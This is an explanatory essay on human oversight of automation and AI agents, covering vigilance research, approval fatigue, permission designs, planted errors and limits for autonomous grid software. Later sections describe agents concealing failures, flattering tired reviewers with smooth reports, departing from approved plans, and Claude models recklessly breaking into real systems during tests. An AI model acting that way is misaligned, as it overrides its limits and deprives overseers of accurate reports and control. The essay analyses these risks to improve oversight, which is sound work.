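*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a well-known experiment in which people had to supervise automation while doing other work. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed, and the volunteers had to notice when it did. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied over the session for others.

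After about 20 minutes, people whose automation's reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability, who had more reason to keep checking it. But another group, whose only task was to monitor the gauges, detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or variable.

The last result and Mackworth's can both be right, even though his volunteers also had only one thing to watch, because the tasks differed in how often signals came and how easy they were to see. Together, the findings suggest that an employer can't solve the problem just by giving supervisors nothing else to do. That may improve detection over a short session, but the vigilance decrement returns in a long, uneventful one.

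The National Academies point out in their report on human-AI teaming that automation is often meant to free people for other tasks, which both enables and encourages them to turn their attention away from it. An engineer who starts a coding agent and then answers her email is using the agent as its makers intended, but she is in roughly the same position as the volunteers who missed the most failures.

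The experiment also implies that improving an AI system can make its supervisor less attentive. She may stay alert when the system fails unpredictably, but she comes to see checking as a waste of time when it performs more consistently. Making the software worse is not a sensible remedy, so the company has to maintain her attention in some other way.

### When the operator loses track

Even a supervisor who notices a failure immediately may not know what to do about it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide alone.

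People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. A person who only watches does not have to work out how the facts fit together, as they would if they had to choose a route.

A control-room supervisor may know that a power line is at 108% of its rating but not which switching steps put it there. She then has to reconstruct the last ten minutes before she can safely change anything. The time she needs to take over matters most when the AI normally runs without her.

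This finding suggested a compromise in which people make part of the decision and the machine does the rest, but later experiments only partly supported it. The National Academies conclude that people have better situation awareness at intermediate levels of automation than at full automation, but that the improvement is generally too small to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. They also warn that clearer displays help only after the operator has turned her attention to the system.

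In a more general pattern called the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves performance while everything works, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. Performance averaged over many ordinary days will therefore make high automation look good, and the employer may not notice the drawback until it has to rely on the supervisor.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about plants such as chemical works and steel mills. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask the operator to check that the automatic system is working, although they installed it because it does the job better than a person can.

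Bainbridge argued that operators need practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of the process to take over well. They get both from running the plant by hand and lose them when it is automated. The better the automation works, the less practice they get at the manual control they may suddenly have to resume.

Suppose the grid software returns control of the eastern district to its operator ten times a year, and many of the cases are fairly easy. After several upgrades, it returns control only once every two years, when it meets a problem that even the improved version can't solve. The operator now has far less practice and faces harder cases. Casner and colleagues' study of airline pilots suggests that her ability to diagnose the problem would decline sooner than her ability to carry out the switching.

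Bainbridge also saw that the first supervisors of an automated plant can hide the problem, because they learned the work before it was automated. Their successors lack that experience. A company may therefore conclude from ten good years that supervision works, when those years depended on skills it no longer teaches. She thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human help, might require the greatest investment in training.

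Even if her argument is right, automation can make a system safer overall. Suppose the operator used to rescue the district in 95% of handovers and had 20 handovers over two years. That would lead to one failure on average. If she now succeeds only 60% of the time but has a single handover in that period, the average is 0.4 failures. The public is safer even though she has become much worse at the job. The danger is in relying on her as if she still succeeded 95% of the time, for example by leaving out a backup system because a trained person is present.

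### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

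The system had been driving for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It then waited a second before acting, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that weren't there. They faced the same trade-off as the supervisor with 50 needless stops, and accepted slower responses to real emergencies to reduce false alarms. They relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies when the system responded too late. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency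 braking while its system was driving.

The employee was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down at it repeatedly during the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact, began to steer only just before it, and braked after the car had hit Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

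The investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, did not supervise its operators effectively and lacked an adequate way to counter their complacency. It had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, so an operator could repeatedly break the rule against using a phone without a manager finding out. The investigators attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the fact that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk.

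Nineteen minutes is close to the time at which complacency appeared in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, but the crash isn't a clear example of the same effect. None of their volunteers was watching television, and the operator didn't become distracted gradually after a period of careful watching. A driver who streams a programme at 40 miles an hour is at fault by any ordinary standard.

Uber could still have expected some of its operators to behave this way. It asked people to sit alone at night, on a test route they drove repeatedly, and watch a system that usually needed no help. Its safety case depended on their attention, which the company barely measured. Dismissing this operator a week earlier would have put another person in the same job under the same conditions.

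### Is it complacent to check a reliable system less?

Some researchers object to the idea of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often she should have checked. Checking takes time from other tasks, and a sensible operator checks a system more often if it fails often. Even an operator who checks as often as she should will miss faults that occur between checks, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency.

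A good objection to the 1993 experiment is that the volunteers also had to steer and manage fuel, so the time they took from the gauges may have been well spent. This objection also fits the evidence that people become stricter about reporting signals as they learn how rare signals are.

A rational amount of checking can still give poor protection. Suppose that checking one of the grid software's actions takes a minute, that two in 1,000 are faulty and that a fault usually takes three hours to put right. An unchecked action then leads to about 22 seconds of repair work on average, so it isn't worth spending a minute checking each one. The operator checks one action in 20 to make sure that the failure rate hasn't risen. Even if she recognises every fault she looks at, 95% of all faults go through, which is reasonable when each takes about three hours to put right.

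Now suppose that one fault in 500 causes a blackout that does as much damage as 20,000 hours of lost work. Such a fault occurs once in 250,000 actions, but it adds the equivalent of nearly five minutes of lost work to the average unchecked action. Checking every action is now worthwhile if the checks catch most of these faults. The operator cannot learn this from experience, because if the software carries out 1,000 actions a month, she would wait about 21 years on average to see one such blackout.

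A clean record doesn't help the operator much either. If an event has never occurred in a series of trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. After 10,000 actions without a blackout, the rate could still be three in 10,000, which is 75 times the rate in this example. Her level of checking can therefore be reasonable given everything she has seen but far too low for the real risk. Only someone who studies how the system could fail, and how much harm each failure would do, can tell her that.

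The argument for occasional checks is also strongest for faults that persist until someone looks. A stuck gauge will still be stuck when the operator checks it in ten minutes, but many faulty actions cause harm immediately. A driver who looks at the road for one second in every 20 would see a hazard that lasts 5.6 seconds only about a third of the time, and sometimes too late to brake. Even if that schedule suits the car's usual reliability, someone who steps into the road needs a safeguard that works when the driver isn't looking.

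## What does active supervision consist of?

A supervisor who only watches a reliable system tends to miss its rare faults, so the usual remedy is to require her approval before each action. Many AI coding agents work this way, waiting for the user to allow or refuse each command or file change.

### Approving every action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people review such requests. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no damage.

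Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The check is an AI classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

The testers did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, which sets in when people must approve many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session.

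The testers also added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, which it published when it announced that the automated check would become the default for most of its subscribers. The setting was also artificial, since the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a paid study couldn't cause real damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but points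 out that the check still missed 11% of the harmful commands.

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The low refusal rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The higher rate for plans suggests that people think about a plan before approving it. It doesn't measure how often people catch flawed plans, because many who reject a plan may simply want something different.

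Users describe their own habits more favourably than the experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

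The approval requests themselves are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which even a well-rested user would struggle to assess.

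### Hospital alerts

Doctors have had the same problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may show an alert that the drug interacts with another, and the doctor can override the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts. The earlier studies it cites report rates from 58% to 96%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so doctors also dismiss the alerts that could prevent harm.

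But high override rates are not inevitable:

| Alerts | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Drug interactions, one hospital | 92% |
| Medication alerts, Saudi Arabia | 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit |
| Painkiller alerts based on a genetic test | 37% overall, 14% for inpatients |

The Saudi figures come from 46,212 alerts in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers the genetic alerts, which appear only for patients whose genes affect how quickly they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of these alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% of the rest, as calculated from the study's counts. A doctor may reasonably think that a patient who tolerated the drug can have it again,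 or may just be renewing an old prescription.

An override can also be the right response to a bad alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds doctors to verify a patient's medicines but goes off if they open the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Override and approval rates therefore can't show how many real dangers people miss, and neither can the lawyer's rate of agreement with her AI tool.

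### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. The table applies them to a hypothetical engineer at an online bookshop who is supervising an agent as it moves 200,000 customer records to a new database.

| Condition | What the engineer needs | What could prevent it |
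|---|---|---|
| Information ("epistemic access") | To know what the agent is doing, what could go wrong and how to prevent it | Requests that show a command but not which records it will change |
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | A way to stop the agent or undo its work | A stop button that takes effect only after a deletion has finished |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and act on her own decisions | A long night shift in which almost nothing happens |
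| Motivation ("fitting intentions") | To want to prevent harm | A bonus for finishing the move by Friday |

For Sterz and colleagues, self-control depends on the job as well as the person's character. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks self-control in their sense, however conscientious she is. They also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for preventing the harm. An employer that gives its supervisor no usable information therefore can't fairly blame her for what she missed.

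Well-meant rules can reduce motivation. Holding people accountable may make them more attentive, but if they have to file a report every time they override the system, they may stop overriding it. The bakery's lawyer avoided this problem by recording a reason for every decision, including decisions to accept a draft.

These conditions are more useful for finding gaps in a job than for predicting how well someone will do it. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much information or power is enough. Their definition is also partly circular, because whenever the engineer misses a fault, we can say she lacked the information to recognise it.

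*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the first two conditions more specific by asking whether the relevant information is available, whether the supervisor notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. Suppose 800 customer records fail to convert. If the agent doesn't log the failures, the bookshop needs a better log. If the agent records them on line 4,000 of a log that nobody reads to the end, the engineer needs an alert. If she sees "800 skipped" and thinks the records were duplicates, she needs training or a clearer label.

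For interventions, they ask whether the supervisor can act, which depends on her authority, skill and willingness, and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. The engineer may have permission to restore the old database but need six hours to do it, when the shop opens in two.

Gaube and colleagues also want separate layers of oversight, because some faults are invisible in a single case. A recruiter who checks one application at a time can't see that the software rejects older applicants more often, but someone who analyses a month of results can. However, adding overseers can make it less clear who is responsible. The researchers found this risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where two people both had the job of overseeing the software.

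### Reviewing plans and finished batches

The bookshop's agent proposes to copy the records, convert them, connect the website to the new database and delete the old one an hour later. The engineer reads the plan and notices that she will have no old database to go back to if customers report problems the next morning. She tells the agent to keep it for a month. If she had approved each step separately, the request to delete the old database would have looked like the expected last step.

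Users seem to like this kind of review. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work partway through a task rather than only at the end. But neither these preferences nor the 39% rejection rate measures how well people detect faults. A better test would plant serious faults in plans and in single requests, then compare how many faults people caught in each.

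Even a careful review of a plan can't catch an agent that departs from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. The engineer also needs an alert when the agent does something that isn't in the plan.

An operator can review finished work in batches. Suppose an agent converts the first 500 of 200,000 records and shows her all the changes together. She sees that every surname with an accent has lost a letter, a pattern she might have missed approving the records one at a time. She corrects the rule before the agent converts the other 199,500.

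Reviewing a batch still takes effort. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which code reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. Developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review, and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

The same paper points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the finished work. The bookshop's agent might upload the customer file to a public website to convert it, then return 500 perfect records. Inspecting the records would not reveal the leak. Batch review is therefore best when the company can undo the work and the agent can't reach anything outside.

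### Asking only about costly or irreversible steps

The engineer could let the agent copy and convert records freely but require her approval before it deletes anything or changes the live website. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using Claude appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. The estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the actions and could not see everything that happened to its output.

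In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The evidence from genetic alerts is consistent with this, although those alerts differ from ordinary drug alerts in more than their selectivity.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared several approaches directly. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

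One group had to approve every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participants for approval, including all seven that overreached. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approved every action | Model chose when to ask | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
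| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Asking less often saved a little time but did not improve people's decisions. The model flagged every overreaching action for the second group, who approved 46% of them. With only 18 actions, nobody had time to get very tired, so the experiment can't show whether asking selectively would help over a full working day.

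The third group mostly postponed their decisions by choosing "ask" for 81% of their rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Writing rules may make people feel that they have already protected themselves, but Yan did not test that explanation. Some recruits also joined after random assignment had ended, and all of them went into the third group.

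Not every approval was a mistake from the user's point of view. For example, nobody had asked the assistant to buy $12 travel insurance, but some travellers might want it.

The first group's 60% is still far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan gave people clearer information by describing each action in plain language, and they came across problems much more often because more than a third of the actions overreached. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much each of these helped.

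Selective approval also depends on correctly identifying the risky actions, because the engineer never gets to refuse a deletion that the software has labelled as routine. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences. In a simulation on a deliberately difficult set of tools, it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Planted errors

An employer can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by planting some. In airport security, for example, software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. Anthropic's experiment also used a planted error, and it shows how to do this safely. The dangerous command was only displayed on the screen, so a tester who approved it could not run it.

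Suppose the bookshop plants one fault each working day and the engineer catches 16 of the first 20. Her observed catch rate is 80%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the agent makes only two real mistakes a month, the shop would need ten months to learn as much from them, and it might never find out about the ones she missed.

Planting errors may also improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But that makes the result harder to interpret, since a supervisor who catches 80% of faults while the employer is planting them may catch fewer after it stops. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If they are all misspelled names, the engineer may get better at catching those and still miss other faults.

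Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator who misses errors should get a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that measuring missed errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the results in performance reviews. If the engineer's pay depends on how many planted faults she catches, her safest response is to reject anything slightly odd. The shop should therefore also count how much sound work she rejects.

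### Manual work, breaks and rotation

Briefly handing a task back to the supervisor can restore her attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation similar to the one in which people overlooked failures of a steadily reliable system. One group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took them over. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

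The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how often a supervisor with a year in the job would need to take over. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that changing the degree of automation as conditions change generally improved performance and people's understanding of the automation. It also helped them recognise and recover from failures, but O'Hara and Higgins call the research limited.

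These handovers are meant to restore attention within a shift, whereas the unaided practice that maintains skills must continue for years. Handovers are also easier to arrange for some tasks than others. Anyone who knows the gauges can start watching them at any moment, but an engineer who takes over a half-written program must first understand it. At the bookshop, she could convert 50 records by hand between batches to remind herself what a correct record looks like.

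Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people. Mackworth's clock-watchers did better after half an hour's rest, but nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that a break that fully restored the testers' early performance would raise the share of dangerous commands they refused from 5% to 17%, more than tripling it but still letting most of those commands through.

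A drawback of rotation is that the new supervisor doesn't know what the agent has been doing. The engineer who starts at midnight needs to hear about the 800 failed records from the one going home.

Some ways of organising the work are also more motivating than others. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors the AI was likely to make or checking that it had treated borderline cases fairly. The study recorded how participants felt about these approaches but did not establish which caught the most errors.

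### Which methods remain untested?

The table condenses Mitchell and colleagues' inventory of these and other methods. A dagger (†) marks the two proposals that are new and untested.

| Aim | Methods |
|---|---|
| Make the supervisor think | Record her own view first; let her choose whether and when to see the AI's output; ask what evidence would change her mind; require verification before a consequential step |
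| Use her attention well | Set limits on what the agent may do without approval; review work in batches; automate checks that need no judgement; design screens that direct attention to risks |
| Measure her oversight | Track how long she spends on reviews and how often she disagrees; plant errors; audit past decisions; track whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise†; track whether the agent's style changes as she tires† |
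| Maintain her skills | Practise without AI; learn which errors to expect; learn to recognise her own lapses of attention |
| Prevent fatigue | Breaks, rotation and shifts |
| Design the role | Choose people with the right expertise; separate oversight from any benefit in approving; remove targets that reward volume |

A method without a dagger still may not work with AI agents, because much of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine or experiments with simpler AI advice. Some of the measurements are also hard to interpret or easy to game. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, the supervisor may have stopped reading the requests, or she may have become faster at reviewing them. If the employer then requires at least two minutes per review, she can leave the request open while she answers email.

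### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that poor supervision can make future AI systems harder to supervise. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. But a tired supervisor approves whatever looks fine at a glance. The model then learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking, so later approvals become even less reliable as a sign of good work. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the approval developers measure doesn't reflect the careful review they want.

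An invented example shows how the incentive can reverse. At the end of its work, the bookshop's agent can write a frank report that mentions the 800 failed records or a smooth one that says the move is complete. Suppose people approve the reports at these rates:

| | Frank report | Smooth report |
|---|---|---|
| Alert supervisor | 90% | 60% |
| Tired supervisor | 70% | 95% |
| All approvals, if 80% of reviews come from tired supervisors | 74% | 88% |

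When most supervisors are tired, training on their approvals favours smooth reports over frank ones, even though the underlying work is the same. It would favour frank reports if every supervisor were alert.

Each part of this argument has some support. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred AI models that agreed with them too readily, and others in which agents concealed their failures. But they describe the full loop only as a possibility, and cite no observed case of it in a deployed agent. One of their two untested proposals is to detect the loop by comparing the agent's style with signs of fatigue in the supervisor.

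Developers could weaken the loop by giving approvals less weight during training, or by using planted errors and audits to check them. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are already replacing some human feedback with feedback from other AI models. This substitution would reduce the influence of tired supervisors, but also of alert ones who could have corrected the system.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

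People who run several agents at once have less time for each. A formula from robotics gives an upper limit on the number:

number of agents = (time an agent runs unattended ÷ time a review takes) + 1

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits this measure, called fan-out, to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. If each agent runs for 18 minutes and each review takes six, the engineer can supervise four agents. She finishes reviewing the first at 9:00 and the other three by 9:18, when the first is ready for review again. If reviews take 12 minutes, the formula gives 2.5, so she can supervise only two.

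With four agents, she spends her whole shift reviewing. With three, she has six minutes free in every 24. Real agents don't all run for exactly 18 minutes, so two will sometimes finish together and one will have to wait. A sensible employer would therefore assign her fewer agents than the formula allows.

*FleetScape* (2026) applies the idea to drones. In pilot studies, each drone needed an intervention from its operator about once every 263 seconds. About half the interventions were take-offs that needed five seconds of attention, and the rest took about 38 or 51 seconds. These figures imply a limit of roughly nine to twelve drones per operator. The intervention times include a few seconds for the operator to work out what is happening before acting. That step could easily be the longest part of reviewing a coding agent's work.

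The formula is easy to misuse. In the original definition, the time unattended is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If an agent could run for an hour without prompting the operator but started damaging records after ten minutes, the engineer would need to use ten minutes.

An employer can also raise the number by making reviews worse. If the engineer cuts her reviews from six minutes to two, the formula gives a limit of ten agents whether she has become more efficient or stopped reading. The review time used in the formula should be the time she needs to catch an acceptable share of planted errors.

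There is evidence that overload weakens supervision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites studies in which oversight became worse when one person monitored several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. The time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of whether the person took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can fall behind the agents long before a visible failure gets through, so an employer may not notice the problem until one does.

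A manager also cannot use an agent's accuracy alone to work out how much of its work needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, the difference is 96 reviews, or nearly ten hours at six minutes each.

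### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users of coding agents often stop approving every action as they gain experience. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

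Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Because they approve fewer actions in advance, they may need to interrupt more often just to keep the same degree of control.

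Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, while 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped Claude because they already had what they needed.

The agent's questions may be as useful as the user's interruptions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A well-timed question gives the supervisor a specific decision to make, so she doesn't have to notice the problem herself. But the agent can ask only about problems it has detected, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The bookshop's agent might ask what to do with 800 records it can't convert, but it won't ask about the accents if it hasn't detected that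 it is removing them.

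## What must people do when the AI is highly autonomous?

When an AI system runs largely by itself, nobody follows each action closely enough to stop a bad one. The operator must instead help set the system's limits before it starts, respond when it calls her while it runs, and afterwards examine what it did. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) compares a person to a policy-maker when they set an AI's goals, safety limits and thresholds for calling a human.

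### Writing the limits

In the control room, the software that runs the eastern district alone may regroup busbars at only eleven substations. Its other limits sound strict too, but an operator who knows the district could find several gaps:

| | First version | Gap | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Relieve overloaded lines | Cutting off customers also relieves a line | Relieve lines without cutting anyone off |
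| Conditions for running | None | The software may act on old data or while a crew is at work | Run only with fresh measurements and the current repair schedule |
| Forbidden actions | Never disconnect the hospital | The software may open one of the hospital's two supply lines, so that a single fault cuts it off | Keep both supply lines connected |
| Damage limit | No line above 90% of its rating | Many permitted actions in a row can wear out the breakers | Also allow at most six switching actions an hour |
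| Calling a person | When two lines fail within an hour | She may have no time left | Also call when a line passes 85% and no permitted action would relieve it |

For an agent that buys supplies, the damage limit would be a sum of money. It needs to cap total daily spending as well as each purchase, because a hundred purchases of $49 would each pass a $50 cap but cost $4,900 in total.

Every limit also has drawbacks. Six switching actions an hour may be plenty on a normal day but too few in a storm, and a threshold of 85% may produce more calls than the operator can answer. The people who set these numbers are deciding how much risk to accept, often months before the relevant situation arises.

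The utility also has to choose what enforces the limits. If they are just instructions to the AI, they work only as long as the AI follows them. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the EU's AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that a system can't override, and that an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. The utility could put a simple program between the AI and the breakers to reject any command that would open a hospital line. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than they can test the AI.

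### When the real limits differ from the written ones

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

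Proper isolation would have kept even a reckless model inside the test. A more careful model might have stopped when it saw signs of a real system, preventing harm despite the misconfiguration. But these two safeguards were not independent. The models had been falsely told that everything was simulated, which gave them a reason to dismiss the evidence when isolation had failed and only their own caution remained. People who believe a test is isolated also have less reason to watch it closely.

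Someone other than the person who configured the limits should therefore test whether they work. Suppose the utility's settings list eleven substations, but an engineer created the software's account by copying his own, which can also send commands to a twelfth. A colleague who only reads the settings will miss the error, but she will find it if she logs in with the software's account and sends the twelfth substation a harmless test command, which will go through.

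She should repeat the test whenever someone changes the network or the account. The utility also needs an alarm, outside the software's control, for any command the account sends beyond the eleven substations. The software's own report that it stayed within its limits is weak evidence, since that report may rest on the same mistaken list.

### Answering a call

At 18:40, the software alerts the operator. A line has reached 87% of its rating, its load is rising by half a percentage point a minute, and no permitted action would relieve it. She has been working on the rest of the network, so she faces the out-of-the-loop problem and must first catch up. A useful alert would show her what has changed, what the software has already tried, how long she has, and what the software will do if she doesn't respond.

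The operator can intervene without shutting the software down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that change a system's behaviour temporarily and then let it resume. She could pause the switching until a repair crew has left, run one substation by hand, or permit two extra switching actions that evening. Each change would end at a set time or after a set event, so she wouldn't have to remember to restore the normal limits. Her screen should also show clearly when the software has taken over again.

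If an operator gets the same call every evening, she is making up for a fault in the design. Herrmann argues that when people have to intervene routinely, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the AI.

### Does the operator have enough time?

A person can serve as the emergency safeguard only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time to act includes any delay in the equipment, such as the time a car needs to brake.

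The call at 18:40 passes this test. Suppose the utility wants to keep the line below 100% of its rating. At half a point a minute, the load will take 26 minutes to rise from 87% to 100%. If the operator needs one minute to notice the call, seven to understand the situation, four to choose a plan and three to carry it out, she finishes in 15 minutes, with 11 to spare. If the software had waited until 95%, she would have had only ten minutes and finished too late. The test also helps set the threshold for calling her. At this rate of increase, the threshold can be no higher than 92.5%, and a sensible utility would choose a lower one.

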